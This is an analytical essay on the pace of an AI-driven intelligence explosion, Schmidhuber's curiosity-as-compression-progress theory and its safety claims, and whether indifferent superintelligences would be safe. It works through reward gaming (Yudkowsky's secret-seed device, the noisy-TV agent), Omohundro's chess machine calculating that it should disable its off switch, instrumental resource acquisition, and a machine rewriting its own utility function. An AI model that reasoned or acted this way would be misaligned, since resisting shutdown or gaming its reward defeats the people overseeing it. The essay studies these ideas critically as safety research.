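An intelligence explosion does not require a machine that edits itself without human help. If AI does more and more of the work of designing the next AI, the company that owns it can go through the same loop of self-improvement with people still involved. The loop's speed depends largely on whatever AI cannot speed up, just as the time robots could save by dividing a childhood among themselves depended on the part they could not divide.

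If AI works ten times faster than people but half of research time is spent waiting for experiments, research as a whole speeds up only 1.8 times. If waiting takes up a tenth of the time, the speedup is 5.3 times, and even an infinitely fast AI could not raise it above 10. Experiments in AI take time because they need a lot of computing, and laboratories have a limited number of chips.

Choosing better experiments would reduce the waiting. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tested whether AI can do this on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding program, the same in every run, carried them out. The model was compared with the best attempt at each task from a group of 24 human experts, and it used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. On tasks like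 these, a laboratory that let the model choose its experiments would gain about as much as it would from having 2.3 times as many chips for them.

Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that rate was steady, the best model in December was less than a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts. Brooks's iPod example is a reason not to extend this trend very far. The iPod's storage doubled four times, exactly on schedule, before the doubling stopped, and the models' efficiency has doubled only three or four times. The result for October does not depend on the trend continuing.

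The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects it to continue in some form. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors think that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029. They now see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

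Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. That is more relevant than the growth of iPod storage because it concerns the process that could accelerate itself. But the estimate covers only one company, and an early speedup could fade as the easy gains run out. Armstrong and Sotala's 95 forecasts are another reason for caution, though the usual mistake was to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. A forecast for 2027 can be checked soon, unlike Brooks's "centuries".

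Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, got less impressive results when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of the standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

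Brooks warned in 2015 against inferring broad competence from one good performance, and the 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores illustrates his point. Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious fault in a machine meant to improve itself, because it has to recognize which changes are improvements. A Gödel machine would avoid the problem by requiring a proof that a change helps, and the Darwin Gödel Machine by running tests, but much of research has neither proofs nor tests to rely on.

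The two sets of results can both be right. In *TasteVal* the models had to get answers from experiments using as little computing as possible, which is fairly easy to measure. Epoch's tasks also called for judgment about what was worth saying. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on work that can be checked and on open-ended work. AI research includes both kinds of work. A laboratory can measure whether a change makes training cheaper, but it has much more difficulty checking whether a line of research will matter in three years, or whether a model's aims are good. So AI may speed up work on making models more capable before it speeds up work on making them safe.

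Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organizations than on the technology's abilities. Brooks reaches a similar view by a different argument. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he argued that people make bad predictions because they confuse processes that run at very different speeds. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype can develop in months. Even software typically takes 20 years or more to come into wide use, and a technology needs more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the world's economy.

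Brooks gives good examples of slow adoption. Linux, the free operating system, dates from 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Engineers defined a new addressing system for the internet in 1996 because the old one was going to run out of addresses. In late 2017 the new system still carried only 2 to 20 percent of most kinds of traffic, though there were no technical obstacles to using it. When a reader suggested that adoption cycles might be getting shorter, Brooks replied that everyone makes the "this time is different" mistake.

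People are usually wrong to think their own time is different, but a technology that helps design its successor does differ in an important way from Brooks's examples, such as Linux, which did not write its own next version. Brooks also allows that once an idea works in the laboratory, there is often a "gold rush", with major improvements every six months or so. An intelligence explosion could happen entirely within such a gold rush. A laboratory that uses its own model for research does not have to wait for factories to replace their wiring or for customers to change their habits.

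Even a laboratory run entirely by machines would have to wait for chips, power stations and data centers, which take time to build, and governments could make it wait longer. The delays that Brooks and Kapoor and colleagues emphasize arise mainly because people are slow to adopt new technology. That is a good reason to expect hospitals and offices to change slowly, but a machine that had escaped its makers' control would not need anyone to adopt it.

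## Why did Schmidhuber expect curious machines to value us?

Schmidhuber expected AI to improve itself rapidly, so he could not take comfort in slow progress. People's safety would then depend on what the machines wanted. His research on artificial curiosity reassured him, because he thought that machines rewarded for learning would find people fascinating and therefore protect them.

### A reward for saved bits

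Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, treats understanding as a kind of data compression, because a rule can replace most of the observations it explains. Someone who knows the law of gravity can record how apples fall by storing only the law, the starting positions and any small deviations. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he describes the history of science in the same way. Kepler compressed the recorded positions of the planets by noticing that they move in ellipses. Newton covered planets and falling objects with one law, and Einstein explained the deviations that remained.

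Schmidhuber's curious machine stores everything it senses and does, and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode that record. Whenever it finds one, it receives a reward:

compression progress = bits needed for the history before learning − bits needed for the same history after learning

If a history took 1,000,000 bits to encode and now takes 900,000, the machine's reward is 100,000. It then chooses the actions it expects to bring more such rewards. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that the count has to include the encoding program. Otherwise a machine could put the whole record inside its program and appear to have compressed it to nothing. The 900,000 bits might consist of 20,000 for the program and 880,000 for the data.

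Like the robot dog on its play mat, the machine gets no reward for watching static. It also gets none for sitting in the dark once it can predict the darkness perfectly. Schmidhuber gives the example of choosing a song. The best choice is unfamiliar but has a pattern the listener can pick up quickly. He doesn't want a song he has just heard ten times in a row, or one so strange that he can find no pattern in it.

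For Schmidhuber, an observation is beautiful to an observer who can encode it in few bits. It is interesting only while the number of bits they need is falling, so a face can stay beautiful long after it has become boring.

Schmidhuber roughly estimates that all the sensory input from a human lifetime would fit in half of a brain's storage capacity. He puts a lifetime at about 3 billion seconds and sensory input at roughly 100,000 bits per second, for a total of 300 trillion bits.

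### From art and science to people

Schmidhuber thought this one drive could explain a lot of human behavior. In his account, scientists design experiments to reveal laws that will compress the results. Artists combine familiar things so that the combination takes fewer bits to describe than the parts did separately, and comedians do much the same. When he was learning to juggle three balls, after the age of 25, he noticed in the mirror that he had an "idiotic grin" whenever he improved. His small daughter grinned the same way when she first stood up.

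The 2008 paper does not discuss whether curious machines would be safe, but Schmidhuber concluded elsewhere that they would be. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that he argued in several papers and interviews that AI would by default be fascinated by humanity and protective of it. The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) expresses the same hope in its headline and reports that he expected machines smarter than humans within two decades.

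Schmidhuber seems to have reasoned that a machine rewarded for finding new patterns will look for places full of them. Living things are much richer in patterns than bare rock, and people also make new patterns on purpose. A machine that destroyed them would lose a source of reward.

This is a reason to expect a curious machine to pay attention to us, but that attention could be unpleasant, because the formula doesn't reduce the value of a discovery when someone suffers for it. Schmidhuber compares the machine's choice of actions to a scientist choosing experiments and a baby choosing toys, but scientists sometimes kill their subjects, and babies break things to see what happens.

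Human curiosity may also be a poor guide to machine curiosity. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, argues that people do not value all bits saved by compression equally. They care especially about faces and relationships with one another, and even their interest in music and mathematics grows out of having a body. If Looks is right, people find each other interesting partly because of concerns unrelated to compression, which a machine with only Schmidhuber's reward would lack.

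The most awkward difficulty comes from Schmidhuber's own theory, in which interest ends when learning ends. Suppose a machine saves 100,000 bits in its first year of studying humanity, and half as much in each year after that. In the eleventh year it saves fewer than 100. Schmidhuber accepts this consequence. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he expects only some AIs to stay fascinated by living things, and perhaps only until they have understood them completely. He thinks most will be more interested in other things. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AIs would lose interest in life once they understood it, as anybody does, and would then find others of their own kind the most interesting sources of information.

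A curious machine could lose interest in people if it found something more rewarding to study. This could happen even if, as Schmidhuber's defenders might argue, people can never be fully understood because they keep changing and inventing. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber himself says that superintelligent AIs will be mostly interested in other superintelligent AIs, and that we need not fear them because people do not set out to kill ants. This reassurance differs from the hope that machines will protect us out of curiosity, because it relies on their not caring much about us.

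### "Low for the next few months"

Schmidhuber spoke most directly about the danger in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview on the forum LessWrong. It had appeared by September 24, 2011, when another LessWrong post linked to it. The interviewer asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe us out, and Schmidhuber replied, "Low for the next few months." He gave no estimate for any longer period.

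The interviewer also asked whether an AI at or below the human level might rewrite itself into something vastly superhuman within hours or days. Schmidhuber called the probability high "for the next few decades", mostly because some of his own work, including the Gödel machine, seemed close to doing this. He guessed that the risks from AI were less predictable than those from technologies such as advanced nanotechnology. He said that most AI researchers did not think the subject was relevant yet.

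Schmidhuber wrote that attempts to ensure there would be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". He argued that once somebody published a practical recipe for a self-improving machine, many users would give it different goals, some in conflict with human ones. Physics and the supply of resources would determine which machines multiplied. He added that the surviving machines would then decide what counted as good, because nobody else would be left to promote other values.

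One reader was shocked that Schmidhuber had not concluded that nobody should publish such a recipe. Another thought he had contradicted himself. If a machine can become vastly superhuman in hours, the first one to do so might prevent rivals from appearing, leaving no competition among survivors. Schmidhuber could answer that the world is large and that even a very capable machine would need time to take control of it, but he doesn't discuss this in the interview.

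The claim about survivors also fits badly with the hope for protective machines, which depends on the machines being curious. In the interview, users can give them any goal. Even if half of the machines start out protective, competition could shrink their share. If ordinary machines doubled in number every year, while protective ones grew by only 90 percent because they left room for people, the protective machines would make up about 7 percent of the total after 50 years.

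Schmidhuber's work suggests two replies. The first is that curiosity helps with almost any goal. In a 2008 paper, he argues that every intelligent system with goals for the future should want to compress its past, because explaining the past better helps it plan. Curious machines might then outcompete incurious ones, whatever their users had asked for. But a machine that is curious only because knowledge is useful will study people for as long as that helps, and may still remove them if they get in its way. Schmidhuber also notes that his argument ignores the possibility that curiosity could harm the curious system ("kill the cat").

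The second reply is that protecting people might barely slow a machine's growth. He points out in Scientific American that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If leaving Earth alone slowed growth by only a billionth, machines that did so would not fall visibly behind in 50 years of competition. This would remove the competitive pressure against protective machines, but it would not explain why other machines would become protective.

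### A billion bits and a short seed

At the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009, Schmidhuber gave a talk on compression progress, and Yudkowsky challenged him during the questions. According to *unforeseen maximum*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, Schmidhuber had proposed the gain in compression as the best and most moral goal for an AI, with science and art as examples of what it would lead to. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could get far more reward from machines that scramble data with a secret key and then reveal the key.

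His point depends on the fact that a short program can produce a very long stream of bits that looks random. Such a program starts from a number called a seed, and anyone who has both the program and the seed can reproduce the entire stream. Suppose an AI builds a device with a secret 256-bit seed:

1. The device emits 1,000,000,000 bits. The AI finds no pattern in them and has to store them all.
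2. The device reveals its seed.
3. The AI replaces the stored stream with the seed. It already has the generating program, so the stream now takes 256 bits.
4. The AI's reward is 1,000,000,000 − 256 = 999,999,744 bits.

The AI can then pick a new seed and start again. Trying every possible seed in advance is impractical, because a computer testing a billion billion seeds each second would need more than 10^51 years. Yet no step in the process involves people, paintings or laws of nature.

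A good scientist might be worth more than such a device at first. If someone discovered a law that shortened a lifetime's record of 300 trillion bits by 1 percent, the AI would gain 3 trillion bits, as much as from 3,000 devices. But the AI could easily build another 3,000 devices, and it would gain nothing if someone discovered the same law again.

The trick works because Schmidhuber's formula subtracts nothing when a billion new bits arrive, but rewards the AI for compressing them. Subtracting the arriving bits from the reward would fix this, since the device would then bring a small loss for the seed the AI still has to store. But most new experiences would bring a loss too, so the AI would do best to avoid them and keep working on its old data.

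*If Anyone Builds It* describes the objection but reports no answer from Schmidhuber. Looks gives the best technical discussion of it, attributing a version to Steve Rayhawk and thanking both Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for their help. In this version, a seed of *n* bits produces a stream of 2^*n* bits, so a 30-bit seed produces slightly more than a billion bits.

Looks observes that the result depends on whether the learner counts a program's running time as well as its length. If only length counts, a short program can try every seed until one reproduces the opening of the stream. That program already describes the whole stream in few bits, so the learner gains nothing when the seed is revealed. If the logarithm of running time also counts, the learner gains only about log *n* bits for an *n*-bit seed, or 5 bits for a 30-bit seed.

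So the problem disappears for a learner with unlimited computing power. But as Looks says, Schmidhuber meant his principle for learners with limited power, which cannot try all the seeds. Looks suggests weighting kinds of data differently, so that the learner gets no reward for compressing the output of such a device but some reward for compressing books or images of faces. This would work if somebody chose the weights well. But the theory would lose most of its appeal, because people would have to tell the machine what matters to them, and curiosity alone was supposed to make that unnecessary.

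One of Schmidhuber's systems, from 1997, suggests another defense. It had two modules that proposed small programs as experiments and bet on their results. A module won reward only if the other accepted the bet and predicted a different result. A module that had learned a secret seed could win a few bets with it, but its opponent could learn to refuse them. Since one module's gain was always the other's loss, the pair could not keep collecting reward from a device forever.

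A more general repair is to reward only learning that carries over to new data. Designers could keep a sealed collection of observations and reward the machine according to how much better it becomes at encoding them. It must also lose reward when it gets worse, or it could collect the same reward repeatedly by forgetting and relearning. If the collection takes 500,000 bits at first and 200,000 at the end, the machine's total reward is 300,000, whatever it did in between. Seeds would be useless to it, because knowing one doesn't help it encode the sealed collection.

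This seems to be the best answer to Yudkowsky's device, but it still gives the machine no reason to value living people, because a sealed collection about human life could consist entirely of recordings. The machine would also stop getting reward once it had learned what it could from them. If the designers kept adding new material to prevent this, a machine able to influence what they added could supply artificial worlds with endless learnable rules, and it would still not need people.

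Schmidhuber's published theory is more modest than the proposal his critics attribute to him. In the 2008 paper, he says that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set by others, and he recommends curiosity as an aid when other rewards are rare. Such a machine would be less of a threat, because it would have a job to do and would not spend all its time on seeds. But its treatment of people would then depend on its job rather than its curiosity.

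Yudkowsky's wider lesson is that people who imagine a machine pursuing a goal tend to consider only the options that would appeal to a person. If Anyone Builds It illustrates this with an experiment from the late 1970s, in which Michael Wade and his colleagues bred groups of beetles for slow population growth. Some of the beetles laid fewer eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some developed a taste for eating larvae, though someone might have hoped for beetles that ate less. Breeding beetles is not much like designing software, but the experiment shows how an optimizing process can meet a target in a way nobody had in mind.

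### What curious agents do

Schmidhuber's first curious system, in 1990, earned reward for prediction errors. In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvement in its predictions because of the problem with static. He reports that in his group's experiments curiosity could also help a system collect ordinary rewards faster.

In 2018 Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards and colleagues tested the simpler kind of curiosity on a much larger scale, in 54 video games and other simulated environments. Their agents were rewarded only for reaching situations they predicted badly, not for winning. They still learned to play many of the games, partly because dying returned them to the beginning, which they could already predict. In one test, a single network controlled both paddles in the table-tennis game Pong and learned to play rallies so long that they broke the software running the game.

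This is about as close as an experiment has come to Schmidhuber's hope, since curiosity rewarded the network for prolonging the game instead of winning it. But the network played against itself, so it had no opponent whose interests could conflict with its own.

The researchers then put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent a button that changed the picture at random. Every press produced an image the agent had not predicted, which earned it a reward. Agents in this maze took far longer to learn the way to the goal, although some got there when the researchers let them run for longer. The button resembles Yudkowsky's device in that the agent could produce the rewarding noise itself, although the button exploits prediction error and the device exploits compression progress.

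Rewarding learning progress does seem to keep agents from being drawn to noise. In 2020 Kuno Kim and colleagues placed a curious agent in a virtual room among moving figures. Some figures followed patterns, some reacted to their surroundings, and others moved at random. When rewarded for learning progress, the agent focused on behavior that was complex but learnable, and it learned to predict the figures better than agents with other kinds of curiosity did. This supports the first part of Schmidhuber's argument, since living things are also complex but partly predictable.

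But the agent could only look. It could not harm the figures, protect them or build something more rewarding to look at, so good behavior in such an experiment is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. *Unforeseen maximum* argues more generally that an AI has fewer options during development than it will have later, so a badly chosen goal may cause no trouble until the AI becomes more capable.

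### Musk's version, and Schmidhuber's since 2023

Elon Musk revived the idea in July 2023, when he introduced his company xAI. He said the safest approach was to build a "maximally curious" AI that would try to understand the universe. He expected it to favor humanity's survival because he thought a universe with people was more interesting than one without.

Musk gave no formula, so Yudkowsky's device does not refute him directly. But without a formula, it is unclear what the AI would find interesting. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually come to harm. Even an AI that wanted to see people flourish would eventually learn all it could from that and turn to something else. Alexander also doubted that anyone knew how to reliably give an AI curiosity or any other chosen goal. That objection applies equally to every plan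 that depends on choosing a machine's goals, including plans to make it care about people directly.

Schmidhuber still offers both reassurances. In May 2023 *The Guardian* reported that he expected AI to surpass human intelligence and have no interest in humans. In a later interview he argued that artificial scientists would be fascinated by their own origins and so would want to protect life, though they would care more about other AIs and space. The two statements are compatible if he means that a few machines will study us while most ignore us. But then our protection depends on those few, and on whether the others let them protect us.

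He also expects people to lose their central role eventually. In organism.earth's *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated talk, he says that the near future will revolve around humans, but he thinks AIs will in the long run spread through the solar system and the galaxy, where people won't be able to follow. He compares the change to the origin of life.

His technical work has moved toward machines that need people less. In the 2026 paper, he and Herrmann look for a way to predict which data will be worth studying, because measuring compression progress after the fact wastes effort on data that turns out to be useless. They prove that, for an idealized learner, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Experiments with three kinds of simple computing system matched the theory. A machine that followed this rule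 would give up on a subject after a long period without discoveries, even if there were more to find, so it would keep studying humans only if we continued to surprise it.

The same paper describes three possibilities when a learner meets a new object. The object may be random, it may contain a pattern of its own, or it may reveal a shorter description of what the learner already knew. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider the last case the most interesting. Yudkowsky's revealed seed is an example of this case, because it reduces a billion stored bits to a few hundred.

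They also consider using language models, which have learned human taste from text, to judge what is interesting. They object that what teaches a person something may not teach a machine anything, because the two learn differently and start with different knowledge. They allow that all general intelligences might "perhaps" come to share one idea of what is interesting. Schmidhuber's older hope depends on something like this, but they offer no evidence for it.

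Machines currently have a practical reason to value human company, or at least human writing. A language model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output gets worse, a failure known as model collapse, so its developers need fresh material or a good way to select from its output. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Position*, treat this dependence as an obstacle. They call for AI development to move beyond human filtering and human-made data, and for engineers to build synthetic environments in which a machine can keep learning by itself. If that succeeds, a curious machine will have a steady supply of things to learn without depending on people.

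## Is an indifferent machine a safe one?

Machines that can keep supplying themselves with things to learn may lose interest in people altogether. Brooks and Schmidhuber both thought people would be safe around machines that were indifferent to them. Brooks expected robots with no desires of their own and little awareness that people exist, while Schmidhuber expected superintelligences with many desires, nearly all concerning one another.

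The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors divide the case for human extinction into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Brooks thought extremely powerful AI was centuries away, so his dismissal of the risk didn't depend on being right about the second premise. Schmidhuber accepts the first premise, so he has to show that the second is false.

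### Harm without malice

In his Robohub essay, Brooks wrote that a malevolent machine would need, among other things, intent and an understanding of people. He said deep learning does not help give a machine intent, or any "wants". He noted that the fear was an old one from films such as *2001* and *I, Robot*, in which a computer decides that people can't be trusted to run things and starts murdering them. He expected robots to be useful tools that "probably won't really be aware of us in any serious way".

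This is a good answer to the films, but a machine that is unaware of people can still hurt them. *Godseed* (2014), an essay that finds most fears of intelligent robots misplaced, mentions that heavy industrial robots have already killed people in accidents. Those robots had no intent, and a better understanding of people would have made them safer. *Godseed* itself argues that only a highly intelligent robot could react in time to save someone. People don't mind that a Roomba cannot tell them from furniture, mainly because it is small and slow.

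Most people who worry about superintelligence agree with Brooks about malice. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a review of the debate, describes the risk as indifference rather than malevolence. The standard reply to Brooks is that harm requires only a conflict over resources. Engineers who flood a valley to build a reservoir harm the animals that live there without any malice toward them.

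### Ants, wolves and locusts

Schmidhuber answers the standard reply with his comparison to ants, which people do not set out to kill. He told BCG that most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, because they share goals and can collaborate or compete. Politicians are interested in other politicians, and frogs in other frogs. He added that all the ants on the planet still weigh about as much as all the people.

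That last claim is probably wrong, though many people have repeated it. Schultheiss and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, combined 489 studies of ants sampled from leaf litter, pitfall traps and trees. They estimated there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or roughly 2.5 million for every person. Those ants contain about 12 million tons of carbon, compared with about 60 million tons in people, so they weigh about a fifth as much as we do.

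An independent estimate is close to this. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) estimate that the insects, mites and other arthropods in the soil have a dry weight of about 200 million tons, and that ants make up about a tenth of it. Carbon is about half of an animal's dry weight, so those 20 million tons of ants would contain about 10 million tons of carbon. Both estimates are uncertain, and Schultheiss and colleagues left out ants that live underground, but the true figure would have to be five times theirs for ants to match humanity's biomass.

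Schmidhuber could correct the figure and keep the argument, since 20 quadrillion ants are still doing well. His choice of ants is a bigger problem, because they are tiny, can live alongside our farms and houses, and seldom take much that we want. Larger animals that needed the same land have done much worse. By Schultheiss and colleagues' figures, wild mammals together weigh only about an eighth as much as people. Livestock outweigh people, but farmers keep them to use them.

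Humans have deliberately attacked some of their competitors. People in Britain, for example, hunted wolves to extinction, partly to protect sheep. The Rocky Mountain locust is a better test of whether indifference is safe. In the 1870s its swarms stripped farms across the American West. Farmers burned and crushed the insects, sometimes for a bounty, but couldn't stop them. Yet the species was extinct within about thirty years. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood has argued that settlers destroyed it by accident when they plowed and grazed the mountain valleys where it laid its eggs.

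Schmidhuber's comparison with ants is about whether a species survives, and a species can survive while many of its members are killed. A builder who clears a site for a parking lot destroys the ant nests under it without noticeably changing the worldwide total. People would want much more from superintelligent machines than the survival of some humans.

The comparison also leaves out that ants did not build us and cannot switch us off. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had been able to choose what humans want. In one of his stories, the ants end up worse off than if humans had ignored them. The humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies, where some eat a lot of ants before anyone spears them.

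Conitzer grants that the ant analogy is "very much broken", because ants and people both evolved, whereas people created AI. We therefore have more influence over machines than ants have over us. But machines also have a reason to pay attention to us, since we might shut them down or build a rival. By Schmidhuber's own account, beings take an interest in potential competitors.

### The chess machine and the off switch

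Stephen Omohundro had already worked out the standard reply in detail by September 2007, when he spoke at the same San Francisco summit as Brooks. He was not an outsider to the field, as his company was itself trying to build a self-improving AI. In his talk, Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, started from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. A rational agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how much the agent prefers it. The agent also has beliefs about how likely each outcome is, and it picks the action with the highest expected utility:

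expected utility = the sum, over all outcomes, of probability × utility

Omohundro argued that a self-improving machine would come to behave like this whatever its original design, because any other behavior wastes resources. For example, a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. A machine that could inspect its own program would find and remove such loops.

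Animals do not reliably get rid of such faults. Omohundro described a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and attacked it for hours every day for a month. Evolution corrects only mistakes that leave animals with fewer offspring, and few of the bird's ancestors had encountered a shiny bumper. A self-improving machine would look for its weaknesses before anything exploited them.

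Such a machine could have almost any goal, but Omohundro thought it would nearly always acquire the same four drives:

- Efficiency, or getting more from the resources it already has.
- Self-preservation, because it usually cannot achieve its goal once somebody has switched it off.
- Acquisition of more matter, energy, space and time.
- Creativity, or finding new ways to achieve the goal.

He warned that someone might write a chess program and find that "the damn thing is trying to protect itself from being shut off". Suppose the machine's only goal is to win as many games as possible, and it predicts that it will win 1,000 more if it stays on. There is a 5 percent chance that its operator will switch it off before the next game. Disabling the switch would take as long as playing one game.

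- If it leaves the switch alone, its expected number of wins is 0.95 × 1,000 = 950.
- If it disables the switch, the number is 1,000 − 1 = 999.

So the machine disables the switch. Its calculation involves no malice or fear of death, and the only information it uses about its operator is the 5 percent.

If a programmer subtracted 100 points for touching the switch, disabling it would be worth 899, and the machine would leave it alone. Omohundro called these tendencies drives because an explicit goal like this can override them, though the override somewhat hinders the machine's other aims. But if the operator became nervous and the chance of a shutdown rose to 50 percent, leaving the switch alone would be worth only 500, and the machine would disable it despite the penalty. The penalty has to be larger than anything the machine could gain by ignoring it, and the programmer has to think of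 every way the machine could avoid a shutdown. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy make a similar point in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023). Some skeptics would give machines universal constraints and selfless, limited aims, and they reply that Omohundro had already described machines that find ways around such constraints.

Of Omohundro's drives, the drive to acquire resources most directly threatens bystanders, since people live on land and use energy that a machine could put to other purposes. He feared that a machine with only the first three drives would behave like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath". But he expected creativity to push in a more human direction, perhaps even toward music and poetry. He was warning about a default that he thought good design could change, and he thought people still had time to choose good goals for the machines.

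Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made two separate claims in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a machine will not necessarily become kinder as it becomes more intelligent. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate goals are useful for achieving a wide range of final goals. These include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Together, the two claims explain how a machine with a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, might end up taking all available resources.

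In his version, Bostrom is more careful about self-preservation. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips might allow itself to be switched off if its replacement would make more of them. But we can't tell from either thesis how likely a dangerous machine is. The orthogonality thesis covers every possible mind, while engineers will build only a few of them and will try to choose safe ones.

### Must a capable machine want more of everything?

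Omohundro's argument depends heavily on the claim that self-improving machines turn into maximizers. *The Singularity Controversy* points out that such arguments cover only machines that improve themselves and pursue a utility function. A machine trained in some other way might never become one of these.

The driver's circular trip shows one gap in the argument. The trip is a waste only if the driver cares about nothing except where the car ends up, and a driver might enjoy the road. The need to avoid waste therefore does not determine what an agent wants. A machine that always lets its operators switch it off could be perfectly rational if its utility function ranks cooperating with them above everything else. Omohundro's mathematics is compatible with such a machine, so it cannot show that engineers will fail to build one.

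Goals can also be limited. A machine that has to win ten games and then stop has no use for a bigger computer once it has won them. Bostrom replies that the machine could never be completely sure it had counted correctly, and might keep gathering resources to check. That would follow if the machine tried to be as certain as possible, but a designer could tell it to stop once it is 99 percent sure.

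*Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) distinguishes the danger that a machine will find a loophole in its goals from the danger that it will put its own survival first, as any successful organism does. It argues that a machine designed by people would eventually exploit the ultimate loophole by rewriting its own utility function to give itself the highest possible score. The machine would then have no reason to do anything. On this account, only machines that had evolved would keep going, because evolution eliminates whatever stops trying to survive.

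Omohundro expected the opposite, that a machine would guard its utility function and lock copies of it in safe places. Which of them is right depends on what the machine values. Suppose somebody offers the chess machine a rewrite that would leave it perfectly satisfied without playing. If it values winning games, it will refuse, because the rewritten machine would win none. If it values the number in its memory that records its success, it will accept. But it may still be dangerous in the second case, since it would have a reason to stop anyone from resetting the number.

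### Could a machine that cannot die have motives?

Inman Harvey, a researcher at the University of Sussex, came to the question from evolutionary robotics. In this method, an engineer tries out many control programs on a robot, keeps those that score best, copies them with small random changes and repeats the process. The engineer decides what counts as a good score. In *Inman Harvey* (2008), an interview for the podcast Talking Robots, he was already discussing how the robots of the time lacked any motivation to survive.

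Harvey (2024) applied this to existential risk in *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*. He credits deep learning to ideas inspired by living things, but argues that researchers have nearly always used it to make tools that serve people and have no agency or motivations of their own. The risks may therefore be the fault of human users alone, because "the robots could not care less".

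*Robots* (2022) explains more fully why mortality might matter. Organisms may die if they fail to meet their needs, whereas a computer can sit idle forever and does not complain or rebel when the power fails. *Robots* predicts that robots with needs would look for energy, repair their own tissues and invent ways to reproduce. If that is correct, engineers who want to keep machines safe should avoid giving them needs.

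Omohundro's chess machine protects itself because it cannot win games while it is off. This requires a task and some understanding of the switch, but not a fear of death. Evolution probably explains why animals fear death, and a chess program has no comparable history. Harvey may therefore be right about where biological motives come from and still be wrong that machines without them are harmless.

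He could answer that the task belongs to whoever set it, so that person is the one to worry about. *Godseed* takes the same view and points to drone strikes as the real scandal. That may settle who deserves the blame, but it helps bystanders less, because the person who set the task might not have known what the machine would do to complete it.

Hossaini's *Modelling the Threat from AI* also starts from biology but reaches a more worrying conclusion. Hossaini agrees that current systems pursue only the goals people assign to them, but sees a more plausible and immediate threat in a digital system that acquires the agency of a living thing, using energy from its surroundings to maintain and reproduce itself. Such a system would not have to be very intelligent. Computer viruses already copy themselves without wanting anything, and the ones that are hardest to remove tend to last longest. So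 Harvey's reassurance holds only as long as nobody builds machines that survive and multiply on their own.

### Would it be worth the trouble?

Some of the best objections to Omohundro accept that a machine might be a maximizer but deny that it would gain anything by getting rid of us. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that no species dies out just because a more intelligent one exists. One species causes another's extinction by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment. They cite the Late Devonian period, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

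This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence leads to conquest. But it also supports the standard reply, because the plants harmed their victims without hostility, by growing and changing the air.

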